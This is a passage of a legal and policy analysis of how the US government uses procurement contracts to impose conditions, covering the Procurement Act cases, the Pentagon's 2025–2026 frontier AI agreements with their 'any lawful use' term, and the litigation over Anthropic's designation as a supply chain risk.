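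The legal basis was less solid. The government relied partly on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the President issue "policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out. The Act's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing, and it does not mention discrimination. The Ninth Circuit's *Mayes v. Biden* (2023) recounts how lower courts linked discrimination to that purpose. In 1971, for example, the Third Circuit upheld an affirmative action requirement because suppliers that excluded minority workers from the labor pool could raise the government's costs and delay its projects.

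The Supreme Court never settled the question. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), it doubted that the Procurement Act alone could support the order but did not decide whether another statute could. Much of the order also overlapped with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which probably gave contractors less reason to fight it. Its long survival is therefore weak evidence that a president can impose any social policy through contracts.

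President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, without needing Congress. His new order told agencies to require contractors to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law, and to agree that their compliance with that law is material to payment under the False Claims Act. The Department of Labor still lists contractors' duties toward disabled workers under section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. Congress wrote those duties into law, so a president cannot revoke them.

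### The vaccine mandate

In September 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14042, which required agencies to add a contract clause obliging contractors to follow a federal task force's guidance on workplace safety during the Covid-19 pandemic. The task force then required vaccination for employees who worked on or in connection with a covered contract, and for anyone who shared a workplace with them. Employees with a legal right to an accommodation, such as some with medical conditions or religious objections, were exempt.

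The clause referred to guidance that officials could rewrite, so the government could change a contractor's duties without negotiating a new clause. An AI clause could refer to a testing standard in the same way.

Biden relied on the Procurement Act. The acting director of the White House budget office determined that vaccination would make contracting more efficient by reducing sick leave and labor costs. This argument followed a test from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, a 1979 case in which the D.C. Circuit let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price standards. The court asked whether the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in procurement.

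The test is easy to pass. Grant (2022) points out in *Georgia v. President of the United States* that the D.C. Circuit later accepted that an order might pass even if there was a good case that it would raise costs. But an order that passes can still conflict with another law. In 1996 the same court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law allowed such replacements.

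### Where the courts parted

The Sixth, Eleventh and Fifth Circuits ruled against the vaccine mandate, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it. The courts disagreed most sharply about whether the Act's statement of purpose gives the President any power.

In the Eleventh Circuit, Judge Grant reasoned that the President may only tell officials how to use powers that the Procurement Act gives them. Agencies can specify what a product must do, but they can add restrictive conditions only as far as their needs require or another law allows. She found no provision that let agencies set health standards for every contractor's staff regardless of the project. The Ninth Circuit instead read the Act's purpose and its grant of power together, and held that President Biden could reasonably conclude that requiring vaccination would make contracting more efficient.

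The courts also disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates decisions of vast economic and political significance. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, and the Sixth Circuit found no clear sign that Congress had meant a purchasing law to be used for public health. The Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine restrains agencies, not an elected president. It also regarded the mandate as a customer's decision about its own purchases rather than as regulation.

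The Fifth Circuit also distinguished between governing employers and governing employees, which matters for AI. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction* reports that the majority accepted that earlier orders, such as one requiring paid sick leave, governed employers' conduct, while the vaccine mandate governed employees, in particular their decisions about their own health. The ABI reports that the majority warned that the government's reading would give the President "nearly unlimited authority" to add requirements to contracts.

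These rulings did not produce a settled rule. The three decisions against the mandate concerned preliminary injunctions, so the courts decided only that the challengers were likely to win. Biden revoked the mandate in May 2023, and in December the Ninth Circuit vacated its decision as moot, which removed the disagreement the Supreme Court might have resolved. Appeals courts also disagreed about Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled against that order in November 2024, and a Fifth Circuit panel upheld it three months later.

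### Why a statute is safer

The Supreme Court recognized in 1940 that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. Grant emphasizes that this power belongs first to Congress and that the President needs a statute to use it. Congress does not have to show that a condition makes purchasing cheaper or more efficient.

Section 889 bans contractors from using Huawei equipment. If a president had imposed the same ban under the Procurement Act, he would have had to explain how the network switches in a clothing company's warehouse affect the cost or delivery of Army uniforms. The government did not need that argument because Congress wrote the ban. Grant gives other examples of explicit legislation, including minimum pay for workers on service contracts, a ban on contracts with companies that have committed crimes under the Clean Air Act, and the 2018 law on supply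 chain risks.

### Speech outside the contract

Even Congress is limited in the conditions it can attach to contracts. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make someone give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one it could have refused to provide.

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and publicly criticized its governing board, which then ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing a contract in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. Courts must weigh that right against the government's interests as a customer, and the government can still win if it would have ended the contract anyway. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

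*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a condition that organizations had to accept to receive federal funding. Congress funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, but required most of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for the American groups that sued. It held that Congress could decide which activities its money paid for, but could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the program. The Court also rejected the government's suggestion that groups could speak through separate affiliates, because a group could not credibly state one belief itself and the opposite through an organization clearly linked to it.

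That case involved grants, and the government has more freedom when it buys something for its own use. The Pentagon can order a model that answers questions about explosives, because that requirement defines the product. It would have much more trouble defending a contract that required Alder, the imaginary AI developer, to make its public chatbot endorse the government's defense policy, or that barred Alder from criticizing that policy. Anthropic made First Amendment claims when the government excluded it in 2026.

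A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, mainly regulates conduct. Alder could object more plausibly to a duty to publish its opinion of the results, though courts are generally more tolerant of rules that require factual disclosures. It is unsettled how far a model's answers, or the choices a developer makes in training it, count as the developer's own speech.

### Stock buybacks as a condition of defense business

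In January 2026 President Trump used defense contracts to influence how companies spend their profits. The White House's *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026), Executive Order 14372, criticizes contractors that deliver late while returning cash to shareholders through dividends or share buybacks.

The order gave the Secretary of Defense 60 days to take steps to add a new clause to all future defense contracts and renewals. The clause would prohibit buybacks and dividends while the Secretary considers a contractor to be underperforming, producing too slowly or giving the contract too little priority. It would also tie executives' bonuses to delivery and production, and let the Secretary cap their base salaries. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the order does not define its key terms.

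The order cites no procurement statute as its authority, but it is more closely connected to purchasing than the vaccine mandate was. Late deliveries directly concern the government as a customer, and the restriction applies only while the Secretary finds a problem. The connection weakens if the Secretary uses vague terms such as "insufficient prioritization" to punish a company for other reasons.

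Section 815 of the Senate committee's NDAA for fiscal year 2027 would drop the link to performance. From June 15, 2027, the Pentagon could not buy goods or services from a company unless it agreed in writing not to do either of these things:

- buy back its own exchange-listed shares, or those of any parent company;
- pay dividends or make other capital distributions on its own shares.

Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions On Stock Buybacks And Dividends* notes that the limits have no minimum contract value and no exemption for commercial products or small businesses. The Secretary could waive them for a company with an approved plan for "qualifying defense investment", such as new production lines or research that directly supports defense programs and is not reimbursed by the government. A violator would have 15 days to submit a board-approved remedial plan. The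 Pentagon could suspend payments or find the company ineligible for competitive contracts. According to Mondaq, the section would expire on January 1, 2031.

The wording on parent companies closes a gap that section 889 left open. If Alder were listed on a stock exchange, it could not avoid the buyback limit by signing through its subsidiary, Alder Federal. The dividend limit is narrower and would only stop Alder Federal from paying dividends to Alder. Section 815 might not apply if Alder signed an other transaction agreement, because such agreements are not ordinarily procurement contracts.

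The US Chamber of Commerce argues in Semafor's *Debatable* that companies with little defense business would give it up to keep control of their finances. The Chamber is lobbying against the section, but its argument is persuasive as applied to the largest technology companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $62 billion on share buybacks in 2024, while Google's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million.

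Section 815 was not yet law in November 2026. The House version of the bill does not contain it, and Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports that more than three dozen industry associations asked Congress to leave it out of the final version.

### A rule on training or releasing models

Suppose a president ordered every agency to contract only with AI developers that test all their new models for dangerous capabilities and delay the release of any that fail. The order's legal strength would depend heavily on which models it covered.

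The order would probably be lawful under either reading of the Procurement Act if it applied to a model that Alder delivers to the government. An agency can require evidence that software is safe and reliable before buying it, just as it can require tests of a vehicle's brakes. But Alder could release the model to the public first and finish the tests before delivery.

The government would have a much harder time justifying tests of models it never buys. It could argue that an accident with a commercial model might disrupt Alder's work for the Pentagon. That argument might pass the D.C. Circuit's lenient test, but the Eleventh Circuit's reading would require an agency to identify a purchasing need or a statute that supports the condition. A general concern for public safety would not meet that requirement.

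The major questions doctrine might or might not bar the order. The order would bind only a handful of frontier developers and govern the companies' own conduct, which the Fifth Circuit treated as more acceptable than interfering with employees' medical decisions. But it could delay products that hundreds of millions of people use, and no president has used the Procurement Act to decide when a company may release a product to the public.

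Congress could remove most of these doubts by writing the condition into a statute, as it did with section 889. Alder would then have few objections other than constitutional ones.

The Pentagon could also negotiate the same tests with one developer in a particular agreement. The Eleventh Circuit objected to a condition that applied to every contractor regardless of the project, and distinguished it from restrictions designed for a specific purchase. A developer that had agreed to the tests would find it hard to claim later that the government had imposed them unlawfully.

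## The 2025 frontier AI agreements and the "any lawful use" term

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements directly with four frontier AI developers, which gave it an opportunity to negotiate safety tests. The terms that have become public mostly concern how the Pentagon may use the models rather than how they are tested. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its suppliers' own rules should no longer prevent any lawful military use, and every major supplier except Anthropic accepted this.

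### Four agreements, two million dollars each

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, announced an agreement with OpenAI on June 16, 2025, and agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. The official notices, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), describe each as a fixed-amount other transaction agreement (OT) for a prototype, with a value of $200 million. The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, instead of xAI. xAI presumably signed through this company, since the CDAO (2025) named xAI as a recipient the same day.

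The $200 million is a ceiling. At signing, the Pentagon obligated (legally committed) only $1,999,998 to each company, or 1 percent of the ceiling. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* notes that reaching the $800 million total depended on options the Pentagon might never use. OpenAI had just reported annualized revenue of $10 billion, so the amount committed to it equaled less than two hours of its revenue.

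HigherGov is a company that republishes federal award records. At the end of March 2026, its page *HQ08832590012* still showed about $2 million committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement. The Pentagon had raised the agreement's recorded value by one dollar. The records for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase date from August 2025 and would not show later payments. OpenAI also signed a separate agreement with US Cyber Command in October 2025 for "AI platform training". According to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, that agreement committed $3.5 million, more than the $200 million agreement had.

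The official notices listed July 2026 as the estimated end date for the work, but the award records show each agreement lasting two years, until mid-2027. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, and the Pentagon extended it by a year.

Neither side said much about the work. The notices refer to prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", a phrase that covers combat and office administration. The CDAO did not name any missions, but it added that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering questions.

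The Pentagon also got models through other companies. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that Anthropic's model Claude ran on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. The law firm Goodwin (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. The terms for some of the most sensitive uses may therefore be in a private contract between Anthropic and Palantir.

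### What is still secret

The news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained records of the Pentagon's dealings with all four companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described these records in September 2026. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, in one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon responded that this wording came from a draft, not the signed contract (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). The government heavily redacted the records about OpenAI's later move onto classified networks.

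No complete text of the 2026 agreements for classified use is public. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its agreement. Information about Google's agreement comes mainly from anonymous sources, and there is even less about xAI's. OpenAI's excerpts contain no definitions, no procedure for disputes and no rule about which provision prevails if two conflict, so they don't show how a disagreement with the Pentagon would be resolved.

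### How usage policies applied before 2026

Because the 2025 agreements were other transactions (OTs), a developer's usage policy bound the Pentagon only if the two sides had written it into the agreement. OpenAI said in June 2025 that all uses under its award had to be consistent with its usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025). Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as uses.

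In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi writes that Anthropic's original contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses, and that such explicit language is unusual in defense contracts. He does not know how much of Anthropic's protection came from the contract itself.

Tillipman explains that a developer with an OT has only the remedies it negotiated, because the Contract Disputes Act, which governs disputes over FAR contracts, does not cover OTs. If the Pentagon used a model in a way that the developer's policy prohibited, the developer might have a right to suspend service or end the agreement, or it might have no remedy at all.

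A developer hosting its own model could also have cut off access, but would have risked breaching the agreement. If the model ran inside Palantir's platform on a classified network, the developer might never have learned about the misuse. Even a clear right to terminate would only have let the developer prevent further use, because the operation it objected to had already happened.

### The January 2026 memo

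In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum dated January 9, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must now use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

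The memo did not include the standard wording, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a DFARS clause that supplies it. The Pentagon had to persuade each developer with an existing agreement to accept the new term.

Hegseth mainly argued for speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using models that do not reliably behave as intended. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He gave no example of a usage policy that had stopped a lawful operation.

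The term has a stronger justification than the one in the memo. Elected officials and courts are supposed to decide what the military may do, and a software vendor has no comparable authority. Commanders also need to know that a tool will not stop working during an operation. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed that risk.

But the Pentagon could have dealt with sudden shutdowns without removing every restriction on use, for example by requiring several months' notice before a developer withdrew its model. The new term also makes the government responsible for managing risks that usage policies once covered, as *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues. How well it manages them will depend partly on the law, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Congress is far from passing limits on military AI.

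### What the developers accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth said he would exclude Anthropic, which had refused the new term. xAI accepted similar terms around the same time. Google followed on April 27 by amending its existing contract, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar language.

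| Developer | Permitted use | Known limits | Control of safety filters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Some uses in autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions; intentional surveillance of Americans | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | OpenAI's own excerpts |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Domestic mass surveillance; autonomous weapons without proper human oversight | Google must adjust them at the government's request | Press reports with anonymous sources |
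| xAI | Similar to OpenAI's and Google's | Not public | Not public | Press reports |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Similar to Google's | Not public | Not public | Press reports |

The details of Google's agreement come from a report in The Information that relied on one unnamed person, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Axios confirmed the "all lawful use" term through its own source. In a public statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to support national security but did not discuss the agreement's terms.

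The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the agreement as lacking the restrictions in Anthropic's contract. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that the agreement contains limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons but gives Google no veto over how the government uses its models. Both accounts can be true because limits that Google cannot enforce constrain the government much less than those Anthropic wanted.

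OpenAI and Google differ most clearly on what OpenAI calls its "safety stack", the set of technical checks around a model. These include classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited requests or answers. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs these checks itself, supplies its models only through the cloud, and involves staff with security clearances in the work.

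The safety stack may protect OpenAI better than the contract's wording, since a classifier can block a request before anyone acts on the answer. But the Pentagon has permission to use the system for all lawful purposes, and the excerpts do not specify what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request. Tillipman infers from Hegseth's memo that the Pentagon would expect that permission to take precedence.

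OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to be relying on the quality of OpenAI's models as well as the contract. He told employees he hoped the models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, OpenAI can keep its safeguards only as long as its models are better than those of less demanding suppliers.

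### Testing the clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's contract says the Pentagon will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Those requirements already bar the Pentagon from handing that control to any developer's model. The clause allows the use where no such requirement exists, so it adds no protection against weapons that the Pentagon could otherwise lawfully use.

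The main policy on the subject is DoD Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites in its next sentence. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and advance review of some weapons by senior officials. "Judgment" is a looser word than "control". A commander who launches a drone to find and attack any tank in a certain valley has arguably exercised judgment, even though nobody controls the choice of each tank.

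The Pentagon could even argue that the directive never "requires human control", which would leave the clause with very little effect. OpenAI could reply that both sides obviously had the directive in mind. That reading is more sensible, but it means the clause only repeats the directive. Altman had described the agreement more broadly, as requiring "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Those words do not appear in the published contract language.

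The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it without asking Congress. OpenAI says a rewrite would not affect its contract, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". If so, the clause would be valuable, because the Pentagon would still have to meet the current standard when using OpenAI's models, even if a future Secretary relaxed the directive for every other supplier's.

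The published text only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It cites the directive by date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, which could easily mean the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the system. The rest of the contract may resolve this, but Tillipman points out that the public cannot check. The two sides can also change the contract by agreement, and did so within three days of announcing it.

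In practice, only OpenAI can enforce the rule. A civilian injured by a weapon that broke it would almost certainly have no rights under the contract. The Pentagon initially decides whether a use is allowed, and OpenAI then has to discover any violation, which it says its classifiers and cleared staff make possible. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It has not disclosed whether the contract is an OT, so outsiders do not know which rules govern a dispute. Tillipman expects any formal resolution to come months or years after the event.

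OpenAI also argues, independently of the clause, that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only arrangement rules out. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but less so for weapons that stay connected, because a model in a data center could choose their targets. One of the projects in Hegseth's memo would use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and striking a target.

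### The surveillance amendment

Other parts of OpenAI's original contract language also mostly repeat existing rules. For example, the Pentagon may not use the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Act, which restricts the use of the military to enforce the law at home, applies whether or not a contract mentions it.

After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on March 2 that probably creates a new limit. The Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with "commercially acquired" personal information. American agencies can often buy data, such as phone locations, that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The amendment appears to forbid using OpenAI's models to track Americans with such data,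 even when buying it is legal.

But the amendment begins with the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman acknowledges that this phrase might just reinforce the prohibition, but thinks it more likely leaves the Pentagon to interpret what the law allows. The reference to purchased data counts against her reading. If the amendment banned only what was already illegal, that reference would have little purpose, and courts prefer to give every part of a contract some effect.

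The word "intentionally" is a more serious weakness. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a suspect in Yemen, and the answer includes a detailed profile of the suspect's cousin in Ohio. The Pentagon could say it never intended to watch the cousin. The published language does not define "surveillance", so it is unclear whether keeping and using the profile would break the contract.

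OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is easier to apply than a ban on surveillance because it depends on who is using the system rather than why. But the contract language that OpenAI quoted does not include it, so it may be only an assurance.

### What the terms ask of a developer

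In earlier cases, contract conditions required companies to take steps such as removing Huawei switches or protecting Navy manuals. The "any lawful use" term instead requires a developer to give up some control over how a customer uses its AI. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted to prohibit certain uses even if the government considered them legal, while OpenAI's agreement permits uses allowed by the law and Pentagon policy.

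OpenAI's published excerpts impose no duties on how it builds models, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting its weights or delaying a release. OpenAI says it will not give the Pentagon models without safety training, but presents this as its own decision rather than a Pentagon request. The Pentagon could buy a model with no safety training from another developer without breaking any of the published terms.

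Some of the Pentagon's other demands do affect how a model behaves. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion for purchases. The draft request for "minimal refusal rates" and Google's reported duty to adjust its filters would both make a model more likely to follow military instructions. A developer can meet all these demands with a separate version for the Pentagon, so it doesn't have to change the model it sells to the public.

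Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release could have more influence on a developer's schedule. It is also meant to be a primary criterion for purchases, so a developer that wants the business has to prepare its military version around the time of the public launch. The 30 days start only at that launch, so a developer can still delay the launch to finish safety tests without missing the deadline. The Pentagon, however, would have at most a month to run its own tests before using the model.

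## The exclusion of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

After Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes that let officials keep compromised products out of government systems. The Pentagon could instead have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from the developers that had accepted the term. A federal court in California struck down the first designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the second a month later.

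### Two uses and a deadline

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its public one, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at the time, and its security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

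In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Improving the model might resolve the objection about weapons, but it would make the gap in surveillance law more serious.

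Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 until March 4, 2026. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff on February 24. The government does not dispute Anthropic's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied in a public statement on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

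### The announcements and the paperwork

President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting Anthropic the servers it needs to run Claude for any customer.

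The formal documents came afterwards. On March 2 Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum describing the risk. On March 3 Hegseth made determinations under both statutes, and Anthropic received notice of them on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and told officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

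Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. One, in the D.C. Circuit, challenged the designation under FASCSA, the 2018 supply chain law. The law firm Jones Walker explains that a procurement statute requires challenges to some exclusions, including this one, to go directly to that court. The second suit, before Judge Lin in California, challenged the other designation and both February announcements.

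On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked everything Anthropic had challenged before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war.

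### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The older statute, section 3252 of title 10, dates from 2011. Lawfare traces it to a foreign intelligence service's breach of classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. The newer statute, section 4713 of title 41, is part of FASCSA. Both define a supply chain risk by what someone might do to a product, and both mention sabotage and "maliciously" introducing an unwanted function, but the wording around those phrases differs.

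| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon can exclude | The company's products from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | The company's information technology products, including those outside national security systems |
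| Findings the Secretary must make | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company before exclusion | Not required by the statute | Required, with a chance to respond; the Secretary can cite an urgent national security interest to act first |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |

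Under section 3252, the Secretary must also consult procurement officials and explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon rules further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Lin suggests that Congress did not require notice to the company because it expected most targets to be hostile foreigners, who generally have no constitutional right to a hearing.

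Neither statute lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from doing unrelated business with a designated company. The government conceded in Lin's court that Hegseth's announcement on this point had no statutory basis.

### Judge Lin's ruling against the first designation

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking and does not apply to a company that openly insists on its contract terms. Michael had written that the usage limits gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin answered that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly, even if the Pentagon trusts it less as a result. If it did, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult.

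Michael's memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not do this. Anthropic delivers a finished model that does not change after installation, and it cannot access that model or see the Pentagon's prompts. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving it.

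The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. This is a real worry, but it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

Lin also found that officials had skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating with the company, instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress contains any discussion of such measures. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to make easier.

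Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Lin held that the free speech balancing test from *Umbehr*, the Kansas trash hauler's case, did not apply because the government was not acting as a customer when it ordered other companies to boycott Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would win under that test anyway.

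On due process, she followed *Hesai*, in which the D.C. Circuit had ruled nine days earlier on notice to companies before a Section 1260H listing. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. If it had seen Michael's memorandum first, it could have explained that it had no remote access to Claude.

The government's later behavior also made its stated fear hard to believe. Officials discussed working with Anthropic to use its new model, Mythos, for sensitive purposes. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had started using it.

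Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that President Trump had violated the separation of powers. She found that eight civilian agencies had unlawfully ended their use of Claude, but that five others had taken only interim steps. She set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but the Pentagon may still choose another AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the second

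On September 25 Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under section 4713. According to the National Law Review's summary, Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" the model's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but held that section 4713 does not require one. The majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the company's later petition and reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

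In one court, Lin found that the usage limits for Pentagon work were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In the other, Katsas focused on Claude's training. Both can be right, because the contract governs what the Pentagon may ask Claude to do, while training affects whether Claude complies.

But if training a model to decline some tasks is manipulation, the definition covers every frontier developer. The National Law Review points out that ordinary software companies could qualify too. A company that can suspend an account for unpaid bills could "deny" the government its product, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" the product.

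To designate a company, the Secretary must still find that excluding it is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. The court reviewed those findings leniently. Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without labeling the company a threat. Katsas doubted that the label had done much harm, since investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. He also reasoned that an ordinary termination for the same security reasons would have damaged its reputation just as much. That is true only if the Pentagon had announced those reasons, and a customer can usually stop buying from a supplier without accusing it of anything.

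Katsas argued more convincingly that reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, and he accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break".

The court then excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's notice procedure. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court considered the failure harmless. According to Anthropic's petition, the court reasoned that a response from the company would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The court also held that the Constitution allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear from the company later. Anthropic asked for reconsideration, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the company had received the government's decision by June 4.

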